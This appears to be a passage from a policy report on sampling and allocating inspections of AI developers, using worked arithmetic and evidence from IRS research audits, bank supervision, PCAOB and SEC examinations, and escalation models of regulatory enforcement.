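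The program audited between 12,500 and 14,200 returns for each tax year from 2006 to 2015, then cut the sample to 3,400 for 2016 because resources were declining, according to the GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) Officials expected the sample to stay at about 4,000 from then on. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Compliance presence*, so research audits make up less than 1% of audits by number.

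Only 1,500 of the 4,000 returns now come from a random draw across the whole population. For this draw, the IRS groups returns by how much it might learn from them about kinds of error it hasn't seen recently, and chooses at random from each group. It picks the other 2,500 because their filers are likely to owe a lot. The IRS's *4.22.5 Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026), a staff manual revised in August, labels two of its samples "explore" and "exploit", which fits this division.

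Smaller samples are less informative about small groups. Each year the program used to audit more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, and now it audits fewer than 500. Officials told the GAO that the cut would also make the overall tax gap estimate less certain.

Stopping random audits altogether may be worse. In 1995, after a congressional hearing on their burden, the IRS was pressured to end an earlier version of the program. It then couldn't update its formulas, which probably led it to audit more honest taxpayers and collect less money, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024). The Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS, gives no figures for either effect.

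Even a good random sample measures only what auditors can find. When the IRS adjusts for errors that its examiners probably missed, its estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting rises from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. An AI regulator has the same problem. If 20% of developers are breaking a rule and inspections find 80% of violations, the results will suggest a rate of 16%. The regulator can correct this only if it knows its detection rate, which random selection doesn't measure.

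The results can also be very old, and an AI regulator couldn't wait as long for them as the IRS does. Barry Johnson, the agency's former research chief, explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that its projection for 2022 still relied on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

### Finding violations and measuring them with the same inspections

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether the IRS could get both kinds of benefit from a single set of audits. The team, which included IRS staff, ran simulations on the research program's results for 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a computer program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit and received the results a year later. It aimed to find as much unpaid tax as possible and to estimate the average unpaid tax on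 all returns, including those it hadn't audited.

The simplest method, called greedy, is to audit the 600 returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax. The program then estimates the average by predicting the unpaid tax on every return, although most of its audit results come from returns that looked risky.

A second method is greedy with a random share, which chooses some of the audits at random, for example 60 of the 600. The program can again estimate the average unpaid tax by predicting it for every return, now with better information about ordinary returns. Or it can use the random audits alone, but that estimate, though right on average, is imprecise because it comes from so few returns.

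The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, makes nearly every choice partly at random. The program predicts the unpaid tax on each return and can reserve a few audits for the returns with the highest predictions. It converts the predictions into weights, with a setting that controls how strongly they favour risky returns. It then groups returns with similar weights into bins and gives each bin a chance of selection in proportion to its average weight. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin and then picks a return from that bin by plain lottery. Raising the setting moves the method from almost a plain lottery towards simply auditing the returns with the highest predictions.

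Because each return's chance of selection is known, the program can correct for having favoured some over others. The correction, called inverse-probability weighting, divides each result by the probability of selecting that return. A return with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, since on average nine others like it were left out.

The example regulator could do this by hand. Suppose that it puts the ten developers with missing documents in a high-risk band and the other 30 in a low-risk band:

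| | High-risk band | Low-risk band |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 30 |
| Inspections a year | 5 | 3 |
| Inspection probability | 50% | 10% |
| Each violation found counts as | 2 | 10 |

If inspectors find three violators in the high-risk band and none in the low-risk band, the raw rate is three out of eight, or 38%. The weighted estimate is 3 × 2 = 6 violators among 40 developers, or 15%.

Suppose five developers in the high-risk band and three in the low-risk band are breaking the rule. Inspectors then find an average of 2.5 violations in the high-risk band and 0.3 in the low-risk band, so the weighted estimate averages 2.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 8, which is the true number. The estimate can still be far off in any single year, because each violation found in the low-risk band adds ten to it. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 5.3 developers.

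A plain lottery is barely more accurate, with a standard deviation of 5.1, and it finds only 1.6 violations a year, compared with 2.8 for the two bands. In this example, then, using two bands finds many more violations with almost no loss of accuracy. But the regulator must give every developer some chance of inspection, because weighting can't correct for a group that it never inspects. It must also fix the odds before the draw. An inspection prompted by an incident has no known probability, so its result should count only for the developer concerned.

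Henderson and colleagues got a similar result on a much larger scale. In this table, bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is the standard deviation across 20 runs:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with a random share, predicting every return | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
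| Greedy with a random share, using random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All the targeted methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as the lottery, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Greedy's estimate was off by 16%, and giving a tenth of the audits to a lottery reduced this to 6%. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias. (The lottery and the random-audits-only method have no bias in theory, so the figures for them reflect small samples.)

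The researchers consider a biased estimate unacceptable for many public purposes, but a single biased estimate can be closer to the truth. Counting both bias and spread, a single estimate from Adaptive Bin Sampling would typically be about 25% off, compared with about 10% for greedy selection with a random share and a prediction for every return. Over many years, though, the errors in unbiased estimates cancel out, while a biased estimate stays wrong by an unknown amount. In any case, an AI regulator with eight results a year can't train a program to predict every developer's conduct. It can weight its results instead, because bands with fixed odds of inspection already give it the probabilities it needs.

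Henderson and colleagues also tried choosing the returns whose predictions were most uncertain, in the hope of learning more from each audit. This method selected richer people for audit but found no more tax than the greedy method, and both methods' estimates were about equally biased. The program seems not to have distinguished returns it had little data on from returns that are hard to predict even with plenty of data.

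The simulations may overstate how well the greedy method works. They drew all their tax returns from random samples whose make-up changed each year, so even greedy choices produced some varied information. The simulations also did not model how taxpayers would react to a new way of choosing audits.

### What eight inspections a year can reveal

Suppose the example regulator chooses all eight developers at random and its inspections find every violation. If 4 of the 40 developers are breaking a rule, the chance that all eight inspections miss them is 36/40 × 35/39 × … × 29/33, or 39%, so the regulator has a 61% chance of finding at least one. If only one developer is breaking the rule, the chance of finding it is 20%. If each inspection of a violator has only an 80% chance of finding the violation, the chances of finding a violator fall to 51% and 16%.

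If the inspectors find no violators, there could still be 11 among the 40 developers. With 11, all eight inspections would find none about 6% of the time, which is too often to rule that number out at the usual 95% standard. If the inspectors find two violators, the best estimate is ten in total, but by the same standard the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 24.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, did similar arithmetic for a different kind of check. They propose that auditors inside AI companies pick pieces of research, much of it now done by AI, and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. These are the numbers of random audits needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure:

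| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The table's figures are for a company with so many pieces of work that each audit barely changes what is left. With only 40 developers, every clean inspection makes the next one more likely to find a violator, so the example regulator would need 17 inspections, not 22, for a 90% chance of finding at least one of four violators. That is still twice its budget. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that when failures are rare, auditors need signs of risk to find them early.

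Eight random inspections a year will therefore miss a single dangerous developer four years out of five. They also cannot measure whether compliance is improving. If the number of violators halved from eight to four, the average number of violations found would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and chance variation could easily hide that change.

A small random sample can disprove a confident belief. If the regulator thinks a violation is very rare but half of all developers are committing it, eight random inspections will almost certainly reveal the mistake. A single violation at a developer with perfect paperwork shows that perfect paperwork doesn't guarantee safety. Inspectors may also find a kind of violation nobody had thought of, which they can then look for at other developers.

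### Checking claims instead of companies

A regulator can get a larger sample by sampling units smaller than a company. Sampling individual model releases wouldn't help much if each one needed a full inspection. If each developer released two main models a year, there would be 80 releases but still only eight inspections, so the chance of catching a single bad release would be 10%.

Individual safety claims are more promising because each takes less work to check. A developer might claim that outside experts tested a model before release, or that the model refused 99% of requests for help with a weapon. Suppose each of the 40 developers makes 25 such claims a year, 1,000 in all, and 5% are false. Checking 90 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one false claim, as in the table by Bodkin and colleagues. If a full inspection takes almost five person-years, the same amount of work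 spread over 90 claims would allow about two and a half person-weeks for each.

The estimate would also be more useful. If five of the 90 claims proved false, the share of all claims that are false would probably be between about 2% and 12%. For some claims, the regulator wouldn't need to test the model. In Europe, it could instead send an information request for the records behind the claim.

The regulator's chance of finding false claims depends heavily on how it spreads its checks across developers. To save effort, it might visit nine developers and check ten claims at each. If false claims are spread evenly across the industry, it would still almost certainly find one. But if all 50 false claims come from two developers that falsify everything, it will find them only if it visits at least one of the two, and it has a 40% chance of doing so. Checking two or three claims at every developer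 would expose both, provided that the inspectors recognise a false claim when they check it. Arranging access to 40 companies would take more work than arranging access to nine, but the difference would be much smaller where the regulator only needs documents.

Checking developers' claims can replace some random inspections, but not all. It can't find problems that no claim covers, such as a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. Developers might also respond by making fewer or vaguer claims, unless the regulator specifies what they must report. The rate of false claims also counts a wrong date the same as an invented safety test.

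### The burden on developers that obey the rules

The main objection to random audits is that they burden people who have done nothing wrong and pass over known problems. Henderson and colleagues attribute this criticism to Lawsky (2008), and their simulations give it some support. In them, 53% of the lottery's audits changed nothing, compared with 37 to 38% for the main targeted methods. The National Taxpayer Advocate describes people in the research program as "guinea pigs" who pay for accountants, spend days collecting documents and suffer the stress of an audit to help the IRS work better.

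Random audits may also reduce compliance among the people they clear. Studies generally find that taxpayers who turn out to owe nothing pay less in later years, though the results aren't always statistically significant, according to Lederman (2020). These taxpayers may decide they had been paying too much, or that the IRS won't audit them again for a while. An AI developer that passes an inspection could similarly conclude that it had been more careful than necessary.

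But a regulator that never inspects at random may burden compliant developers more, because it can't discover that its score is picking the wrong ones. The Advocate believes this happened after 1995. The burden also depends on how many inspections the regulator chooses at random. The IRS can learn a lot by choosing under 1% of its audits this way, because that still gives it thousands of results. The example regulator has only eight inspections, so even one random inspection takes up an eighth of the total.

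Suppose again that five of the ten developers with missing documents and three of the other 30 are breaking the safety rule. If the regulator reserves two of its eight inspections for a lottery among those 30, it will find an average of 3.2 violations a year, instead of the 4 it would find by inspecting only developers with missing documents. The lottery has only a 19% chance of finding a violation in any one year, but a 66% chance over five years if the number of violators stays the same. The regulator would probably learn more if it used one of the two inspections for a random developer and the time for the other to check randomly chosen claims. Even if those checks exposed no violations, it would find only about one fewer violation a year. That loss seems reasonable for a regulator whose score rests mostly on expert guesses, but it would be harder to justify if the regulator already knew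 of a dangerous developer it had no time to inspect.

The regulator could also reimburse developers for the costs of a random inspection. In 1995 a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people audited under the IRS's research program, but Congress didn't adopt it. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025) still recommends compensating people whose research audits don't change the tax they owe. With only one or two random inspections a year, an AI regulator could afford to cover a small developer's costs. Paying only the developers that pass would slightly strengthen the incentive to comply.

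The Advocate also suggests that the IRS consider waiving the tax and penalties that result from research audits, except where it finds fraud, because people might then be more open with the auditor. Such a waiver would be riskier for AI. A developer that faced no penalty after a random inspection would have little reason to fear being selected, and the regulator would still have to order it to fix anything dangerous.

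Another way to share the burden is to excuse anyone who has already taken part. The IRS leaves people audited in earlier research studies out of later samples, but they are too few to matter among well over 100 million taxpayers. With only 40 developers, the same rule would exclude a growing share of the industry, and the regulator would stop learning about those developers just as their next models came out.

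## Permanent supervision for the largest developers and sampling for the rest

A regulator can also take its largest developers out of the lottery and inspect all of them every year. These firms form a size tier, which gets more scrutiny because its members are large, whatever their record. In the strongest form, called permanent supervision, a team of inspectors works on the same firm all year, reading its internal reports and meeting its managers.

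The argument for a size tier is that harm grows with scale. It holds even if large developers break the rules less often, which they may, since they can afford more lawyers and safety staff. Suppose that 10% of large developers and 20% of small ones are breaking a safety rule by accident, and that inspections find 80% of violations. Ten inspections of large developers would find 0.8 violations on average, and ten of small ones would find 1.6. But if each violation at a large developer could do 100 times as much harm, inspecting the large developers would prevent 50 times as much harm.

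A risk score would also rank the large developers first in this example, but a large developer can lower its score by behaving well, or by seeming to. It can't leave a size tier that way, so the tier protects the regulator against its own mistakes about which large developers are safe. However, inspectors then spend much of their time at firms where nothing is wrong.

### How American bank supervisors divide their hours

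The best evidence on supervision by size comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose supervisors record the hours they spend on each banking group. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) analyses these records from 1998 to 2014 for about 770 groups with at least $1 billion in assets. The average group received about 1,500 hours a year, somewhat less than one person working full-time. Groups with more than $10 billion in assets received about three times the average, and smaller groups about a fifth of it.

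In the researchers' model, supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts have a fixed number of hours. They divide these among their banks to make the total chance of distress as low as possible, after giving each bank a weight for how bad its distress would be. For each bank,

chance of distress = Φ(risk − γ × (log hours − α × log assets))

Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. γ measures how much supervision helps, and α measures how quickly the hours needed grow with the size of the bank. If α were 1, a bank twice as large would need twice the hours for the same effect. Supervisors have divided their hours in the best way when moving an hour from one bank to another wouldn't lower the weighted total.

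Eisenbach and colleagues put α at about 0.6, which means that a bank ten times as large needs only about four times the hours. In practice, supervisors gave such a bank roughly ten times the hours. In the model, the difference comes from the weights, with supervisors acting as if distress at the larger bank would be about 15 times as bad. Because the banks compared have the same safety rating, the extra hours reflect the harm a large bank could do, not a belief that it is more likely to get into trouble.

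Supervisors also responded to risk. Banks with the two worst ratings, out of five, received more than three times the hours of banks with the best rating. But the model implies that supervisors spent too much time on safe banks if their aim was to reduce the average chance of distress. About 5.3% of banks a year failed or had one of the two worst ratings. Weighting all ratings equally would have lowered that share by about 0.2 percentage points, and ignoring the ratings would have raised it by about 0.4. A regulator that looked only at size would therefore ignore useful information.

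Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so simply comparing banks by hours of supervision could make supervision look useless or even harmful. Eisenbach and colleagues instead used differences in hours that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, some banks got less attention because others in their district needed more, and some small banks got less because they were due for examination only every two years and had been examined the year before. Doubling the hours reduced the chance of severe stress in the following year by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and by about 8 points at the riskiest banks.

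The most useful result for an AI regulator is that the Federal Reserve's shift towards supervising large banks after the 2008 financial crisis reduced risk at those banks by less than it increased risk at small ones, according to the model. The Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half, but for banks of the same size and rating, hours at large banks rose by about 90% while hours at small banks fell by over 20%. In the model, the average chance of distress rose even when each bank was weighted by its assets. The shift was therefore worthwhile only if the failure of a large bank does more harm than its share of assets suggests. That is plausible after 2008, when a few large failures damaged the whole economy, but the data on hours can't confirm it.

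Small banks also lose supervision hours when some banks get into trouble and need more attention, while large banks get as much as before, according to Eisenbach (2016) on the New York Federal Reserve's blog. If the example regulator inspects its five large developers every year and one of them has a serious incident, the investigation could similarly use up all the inspections meant for the 35 small ones.

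### Minimum frequencies for auditors and advisers

The Federal Reserve's supervisors have considerable freedom in how they divide their time. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, has much less. The U.S. Code requires the Board to inspect an audit firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 companies that issue securities, and at least once every three years if the firm audits 100 or fewer. The Board may adjust this schedule only by making a formal rule.

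A legal minimum helps with the commitment problem because an inspector can't quietly drop a visit that seems like a waste of time, but it also makes visits easier to predict. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, its inspectors examine only some of a firm's audits and choose part of them at random, and the firm can't influence the choice. A large audit firm therefore knows that inspectors are coming but not which audits they will examine. An AI regulator could likewise visit every large developer each year and choose at random which model or safety claim to examine.

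The example regulator could not follow the PCAOB's schedule. Inspecting 5 large developers every year and 35 small ones every three years would take almost 17 inspections a year, twice as many as it can do.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has no such schedule for investment advisers and examines far fewer of them. It examined 2,362 advisers in the 2023 fiscal year, about 15% of the total, and forecast 14% for each of the next two years, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC: Private funds’ assets exceed banks’*. At 15%, the average adviser would wait six to seven years for an examination. In May 2025 the SEC forecast a further significant decline, according to the law firm report *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* by Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026). One reason is a loss of staff. The examinations division lost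 14% of its 1,079 people in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

Boujoukos and colleagues expect large advisers to "always rank high" in the SEC's selection because of the money they manage and the number of small investors they deal with. Smaller advisers must therefore wait longer than average for an examination. The 15% figure counts examinations by correspondence the same as those on site. A regulator under pressure to show good coverage could keep the percentage steady by replacing visits with letters, so an AI regulator should publish separate figures for each depth of inspection.

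### What yearly visits would cost the example regulator

If the example regulator visits all five large developers every year, it has three inspections left for the 35 small ones. Each small developer then gets a visit about once every 12 years on average. If the regulator picks the three at random each year, about a third of small developers will go 12 years without a visit.

Deterrence alone would take only about one inspection a year, which is enough to give each of the five large developers the 21% yearly chance of inspection that makes a violation unprofitable. If the developers calculate as the theory assumes, raising that chance to 100% deters nothing more. The four extra inspections a year are therefore worthwhile only if they bring other benefits, mainly finding accidents and dangerous models that no threat would have prevented.

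By the figures at the start of this section, those four inspections would uncover about one accidental violation every three years at large developers, or two at small ones. The yearly visits to large developers are therefore the better use of inspectors if a violation there does more than twice as much harm as one at a small developer, which seems very likely. They are harder to justify if a large developer takes several times as much work to inspect as a small one, as is the case when supervising banks.

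Even a yearly visit isn't permanent supervision. If each large developer releases two main models a year, the five release ten between them, and the regulator can't afford a full inspection of each even if it ignores everyone else. A cheaper way to watch them continuously is to assign two people to each large developer. They would read its incident reports, question its safety staff and look at every release, but would not carry out a full evaluation each time. If a full inspection takes almost five person-years, these ten people cost about as much as two inspections. The regulator could add a 21% chance of a full inspection for each large developer and still have almost five inspections for the small ones:

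| Plan for the 5 large developers | Inspections left for small developers | Average wait for a small developer | Small developers the regulator could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection every year | 3 | 12 years | 3 |
| 21% chance of a full inspection | 7 | 5 years | 8 |
| Two permanent staff each, plus a 21% chance of a full inspection | Almost 5 | 7 years | 5 |

The regulator can't achieve both the wait and the result in the last column, because the first requires spreading its remaining inspections evenly and the second requires concentrating them. The third plan looks like the best compromise if two people can learn enough from reports and meetings to notice problems. In Europe, where the regulator has no right to enter a model developer's offices, they would also depend on the developer's goodwill.

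### The neglect of low-risk firms

Size tiers and risk scores both send inspectors away from firms that look unimportant. In *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), the legal scholars Black and Baldwin criticised risk-based systems for concentrating on the largest individual risks and neglecting many smaller ones that may add up to a serious danger.

The total alone doesn't show that the regulator has made a mistake. Suppose an inspection would prevent €20 million of harm at each large developer and €4 million at each small one. The 35 small developers then account for €140 million of preventable harm and the 5 large ones for €100 million. But an inspector can visit only one developer at a time, and each visit to a large one prevents five times as much harm. The criticism is stronger if the regulator can reach many small developers at once for little money, or if the label "low-risk"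 is wrong. Small developers may also become less careful once they realise nobody will visit. This danger grows with time, because the regulator may be judging them safe from habits they formed when they still expected inspections.

The failure of Northern Rock shows how much damage a wrong risk rating can do. The British bank had funded its mortgages largely by borrowing on financial markets. In September 2007, when it could no longer do so, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, had judged that the bank's failure would do great harm but was unlikely, and had planned to leave three years between full assessments. *The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008), a report by the regulator's internal auditors, found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model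 as markets changed, that too few people had worked on the bank directly, and that senior officials had not properly checked the quality of the supervisors' work.

Northern Rock was a large bank that the regulator already recognised as important, unlike the many small firms that Black and Baldwin worried about. It received less attention because its estimated chance of failure was low. A fixed minimum of attention for all large banks would have guarded against this error, but only if supervisors had asked about the bank's borrowing when they visited. The case is a reason for an AI regulator to keep scrutinising large developers even when they have good safety records.

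One way regulators keep track of small firms is the themed review, in which inspectors ask many firms about one subject. The SEC's published priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include advisers' conflicts of interest over fees, as well as firms going through change, such as newly registered advisers and those that have merged, according to *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). An AI regulator could ask all 35 small developers how they protect their model weights, then compare the answers, which would make weak ones easier to spot. A problem that many firms share may only need clearer guidance. But inspectors won't find problems outside the review's theme.

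If the example regulator gave up one of its three full inspections of small developers, it could spend about six weeks of one person's time on a light check of each small developer every year, reading documents and running standard tests through the interface that customers use. This would be worthwhile even if the light checks missed most violations. One full inspection, assigned by lot among 35 developers, gives each violator only a 2.3% chance of being caught, so light checks on all of them would do better if they found more than one violation in 44. If they found one in ten, a small developer's yearly chance of being caught would double from about 7% to 14%. That is still far too low to deter violations, and checks without access to the model's internals will never find some of them.

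Random visits test whether a developer's label is right. Eisenbach and colleagues note that the Bank of Italy chooses partly at random which smaller banks to examine, because it can't examine them all. The SEC uses a different safeguard and gives priority to advisers it has never examined. Under that rule, the example regulator, with three inspections a year, would need almost 12 years to visit every small developer once. If more than three new ones entered the market each year, it would never finish or return to a developer it had already seen. It seems better to give all small developers light checks and assign the remaining full inspections by lottery.

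### Whether size tracks danger in AI

A bank's assets are a fairly good measure of how much harm its failure could do, because they are roughly the amount it could lose. There is no equally natural measure for AI developers. Revenue and user numbers are a poor guide to catastrophes that a single malicious user could cause, and model capability is a better one.

The largest developers have usually had the most capable models, since only rich companies can pay to train them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken this connection. A firm of ten people can download a capable model, train it a little further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and offer it to the public. This firm would be among the smallest of the 35 by revenue, staff or computing power, but it might be able to do as much damage as a much larger company.

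The regulator could instead define the top tier by the most capable model that a developer controls, whoever trained it. The PCAOB's rule is loosely similar, because it counts the companies that rely on a firm's audits rather than the firm's staff or income. But a tier based on capability can grow quickly. If just three small developers adapt models capable enough to qualify, the example regulator will need all eight inspections for its top tier and have none for the other 32 developers. It would then have to raise the capability threshold or give members of the tier a lighter review than a full inspection.

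Permanent supervision may also be the wrong response to a small firm that adapts an open model. Inspectors can make the firm close its service, but they can't recall the original weights, and another firm can repeat the adaptation within days. Inspectors would usually prevent more harm by examining the original model before its developer releases the weights. A tier based on revenue will miss that developer if it is small, so the regulator needs advance notice of open-weight releases from developers of every size, and a few inspections in reserve to act on those notices.

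A developer's size is still a reasonable guide to whether it has the most advanced unreleased models and how many people its failures would reach, but not to who could misuse a model that is already public, for which it is a poor guide. A developer near the size threshold may also arrange its business to avoid permanent supervision.

### Supervisors who stay too long

Inspectors who work on one firm for years learn how it operates, whom to ask and which answers don't fit with earlier ones. They may also start to see its problems as its managers do. They rely on the firm's staff for information, and some may hope to work there. Inspectors who report a serious flaw in their third year will also have to explain why they missed it in the first two. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

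The evidence from American banks is somewhat reassuring. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive 86% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size and rating that aren't among the largest in their own districts. Earlier research by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found that this additional supervision made the banks safer, whereas they should have become riskier if more contact made supervisors lenient. Eisenbach and colleagues confirm the finding with other methods. They also found that more hours made very low profits less likely. That result doesn't depend on supervisors' opinions, unlike results based on ratings, which a captured supervisor might inflate for a weak bank.

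These averages can't rule out capture at particular banks, and the extra attention left supervisors less time for other banks. In a simulation that moved the extra hours to other banks in the same district, distress fell at small and risky banks, but average distress weighted by bank size hardly changed. Supervisors seem to have worried most about the largest bank in their own area, even if it was not especially large by national standards. An AI regulator in a country with one prominent developer might make the same mistake.

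Keeping supervisors at a distance has drawbacks too. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, lists greater distance from the supervised banks and less specialised knowledge among the possible disadvantages of central supervision. In the case of Northern Rock, the auditors complained that supervisors had engaged too little with the bank.

The regulator can keep most of its supervisors' knowledge of a developer and limit their closeness to it by rotating staff. With two people at each large developer, it could replace one of them every 18 months. Nobody would stay longer than three years, and each team would always include someone who knew the firm. Rotation is less effective in a field this small, because supervisors would move among five companies that might all want to hire them. Having different people carry out the occasional full inspection would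 help. If they found a serious problem that the permanent team had known about and not reported, the regulator would have a clear warning that the team had become too close to the developer.

Pressure to be lenient can also come from above, and rotating inspectors doesn't prevent that. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on the PCAOB's inspection staff to overlook problems at the largest audit firms. The yearly schedule in American law would not protect against such pressure, because inspectors can arrive on time every year and still report very little. If an AI regulator published how many serious problems it found at large and small developers each year, outsiders could at least ask why the number at large ones had suddenly dropped.

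## Inspecting more often after a violation

Under a size tier, a developer's past conduct does not affect how often inspectors visit. Many regulators instead use escalation, which means inspecting a firm more often, or penalising it more, after a violation. Shimshack and Ward (2018) describe harsh treatment of frequent violators as standard practice at the American agencies that oversee workplaces, food and drugs, fisheries, energy, securities and the environment.

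One reason to inspect a firm more often after a violation is that a firm that broke a rule last year may be more likely than others to break one this year. Another is deterrence. If frequent inspections add to the penalty for a violation, firms have a reason to comply so that they are inspected less often, even when fines are small.

### Complying to escape frequent inspections

The deterrence argument comes from *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988), which offers a solution to a puzzle about American environmental rules. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty for a violator it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying. Under the one-period deterrence condition, firms should therefore violate the rules, yet they comply much of the time.

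In Harrington's model, firms also think about later periods. The regulator keeps a lightly inspected group and a heavily inspected one. If it catches a firm in the light group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the heavy group. A firm in the heavy group can return once the regulator inspects it and finds it compliant.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 10 per period and the fine is 12. The inspection probability is 0.2 in the light group and 0.5 in the heavy group, and inspections always detect a violation. The discount factor is 0.9, so a cost of 10 next period matters as much to the firm as a cost of 9 now. The expected fine is 2.4 in the light group and 6 in the heavy group, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate in both.

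Now suppose that the firm violates in the light group and complies in the heavy one. Let L and H be its total expected costs from now on, starting in the light and heavy groups:

L = 2.4 + 0.9 × (0.8L + 0.2H)

H = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5L + 0.5H)

The solution is L = 42.7 and H = 53.2. If the firm instead kept violating in the heavy group forever, it would pay an average of 6 per period, or 60 in total after discounting. Complying there is cheaper because, although it costs 4 more than the expected fine in the current period, it gives the firm a 50% chance of returning to the light group, where future costs are 10.4 lower. That chance is worth 4.7 after discounting.

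The same reasoning explains why the firm violates in the light group. Complying there would cost 7.6 more than the expected fine and would remove only a 20% chance of moving to the heavy group, which is worth 1.9.

The firm therefore spends an average of five periods violating in the light group, then two periods complying in the heavy group. It complies about 29% of the time (2 periods out of 7), and the average inspection rate is also about 29%. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate regardless of its record, the expected fine would be 3.4 and no firm would comply.

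Firms in the heavy group comply largely because passing an inspection gives them a chance to leave it. If that chance were only 10%, they would violate there too. With these numbers, the chance must be at least 69% for them to comply.

### How many inspections escalation saves

It is easy to do better than a uniform inspection rate. The regulator could also ignore records and permanently concentrate its inspections on some of the firms, as in the earlier speed-trap and tax examples. An 83% probability of inspection is enough to deter a firm, so an average rate of 29% would keep 34% of firms complying, more than under Harrington's rule in the example.

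Escalation works better if the regulator warns firms it catches violating in the light group instead of fining them. A fine there makes the light group less attractive, so firms in the heavy group have less reason to comply in order to return to it.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, goes further and stops inspecting the light group altogether. The regulator moves firms into the heavy group by lot, and they can leave only by passing an inspection. These are the lowest average inspection rates that keep 29% of firms complying in the example:

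| Plan | Average inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Harrington's rule, same fine in both groups | 25% |
| Permanent concentration on some firms | 24% |
| Harrington's rule, warnings in the light group | 20% |
| Friesen's rule | 10% |

The example regulator could use Friesen's rule on its 35 small developers. After deterring the large developers, it has about seven inspections left, which would deter eight small developers under a permanently concentrated plan. Instead, it could keep a list of 14 small developers and inspect seven of them each year, chosen at random. Developers that pass would leave the list, and the regulator would replace them with others chosen at random. With the earlier gain of €10 million, fine of €15 million and detection rate of 80%, a small developer on the list does slightly better by complying, so the same inspections deter 14 developers at a time.

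However, the other 21 know that nobody will inspect them that year. A developer that passes an inspection can then break the rule for at least a year without being inspected. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but not for a violation that could cause a catastrophe.

Friesen also proves that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same in either group, so being moved to the heavy group is no threat to it. To make firms in the light group comply, the regulator needs the full 83% inspection probability there. Escalation therefore can't replace a high basic inspection probability where every violation matters. For the large developers, that basic probability is only 21% a year, which the example regulator can manage.

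These calculations also assume that all firms have the same compliance cost and that the regulator knows it. Raymond (1999), in a paper also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results don't necessarily hold when compliance costs differ between firms and the regulator can't observe them.

### Laboratory and field tests

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports an experiment in which 114 students at Purdue University played the part of the firm for money. The inspection probabilities were 0.2 and 0.5, as above. In the case closest to the worked example, complying cost 200, the expected fine in the heavy group was 150, and a player who passed an inspection in the heavy group had a 90% chance of leaving it. The model predicts that players will always violate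 in the light group and never in the heavy one. They violated 89% of the time in the light group and 37% in the heavy group.

The model predicts that everyone in the heavy group will violate when their chance of leaving falls to 10%, but the violation rate rose only to 49%. Players seem to have chosen the more profitable action more often, without working out the best plan exactly. A regulator should therefore expect escalation to shift behaviour in the direction Harrington predicted, but by less.

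*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Muller, Friesen and Clark, 2004) compared Harrington's and Friesen's rules with random audits in another experiment. Cason and Gangadharan report that Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. The reduction in inspections was smaller than the table above might suggest.

Field evidence is more limited, because regulators rarely know what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American paper mills in which inspectors visited more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. In another study, of Canadian petroleum storage, inspections reduced later violations only slightly.

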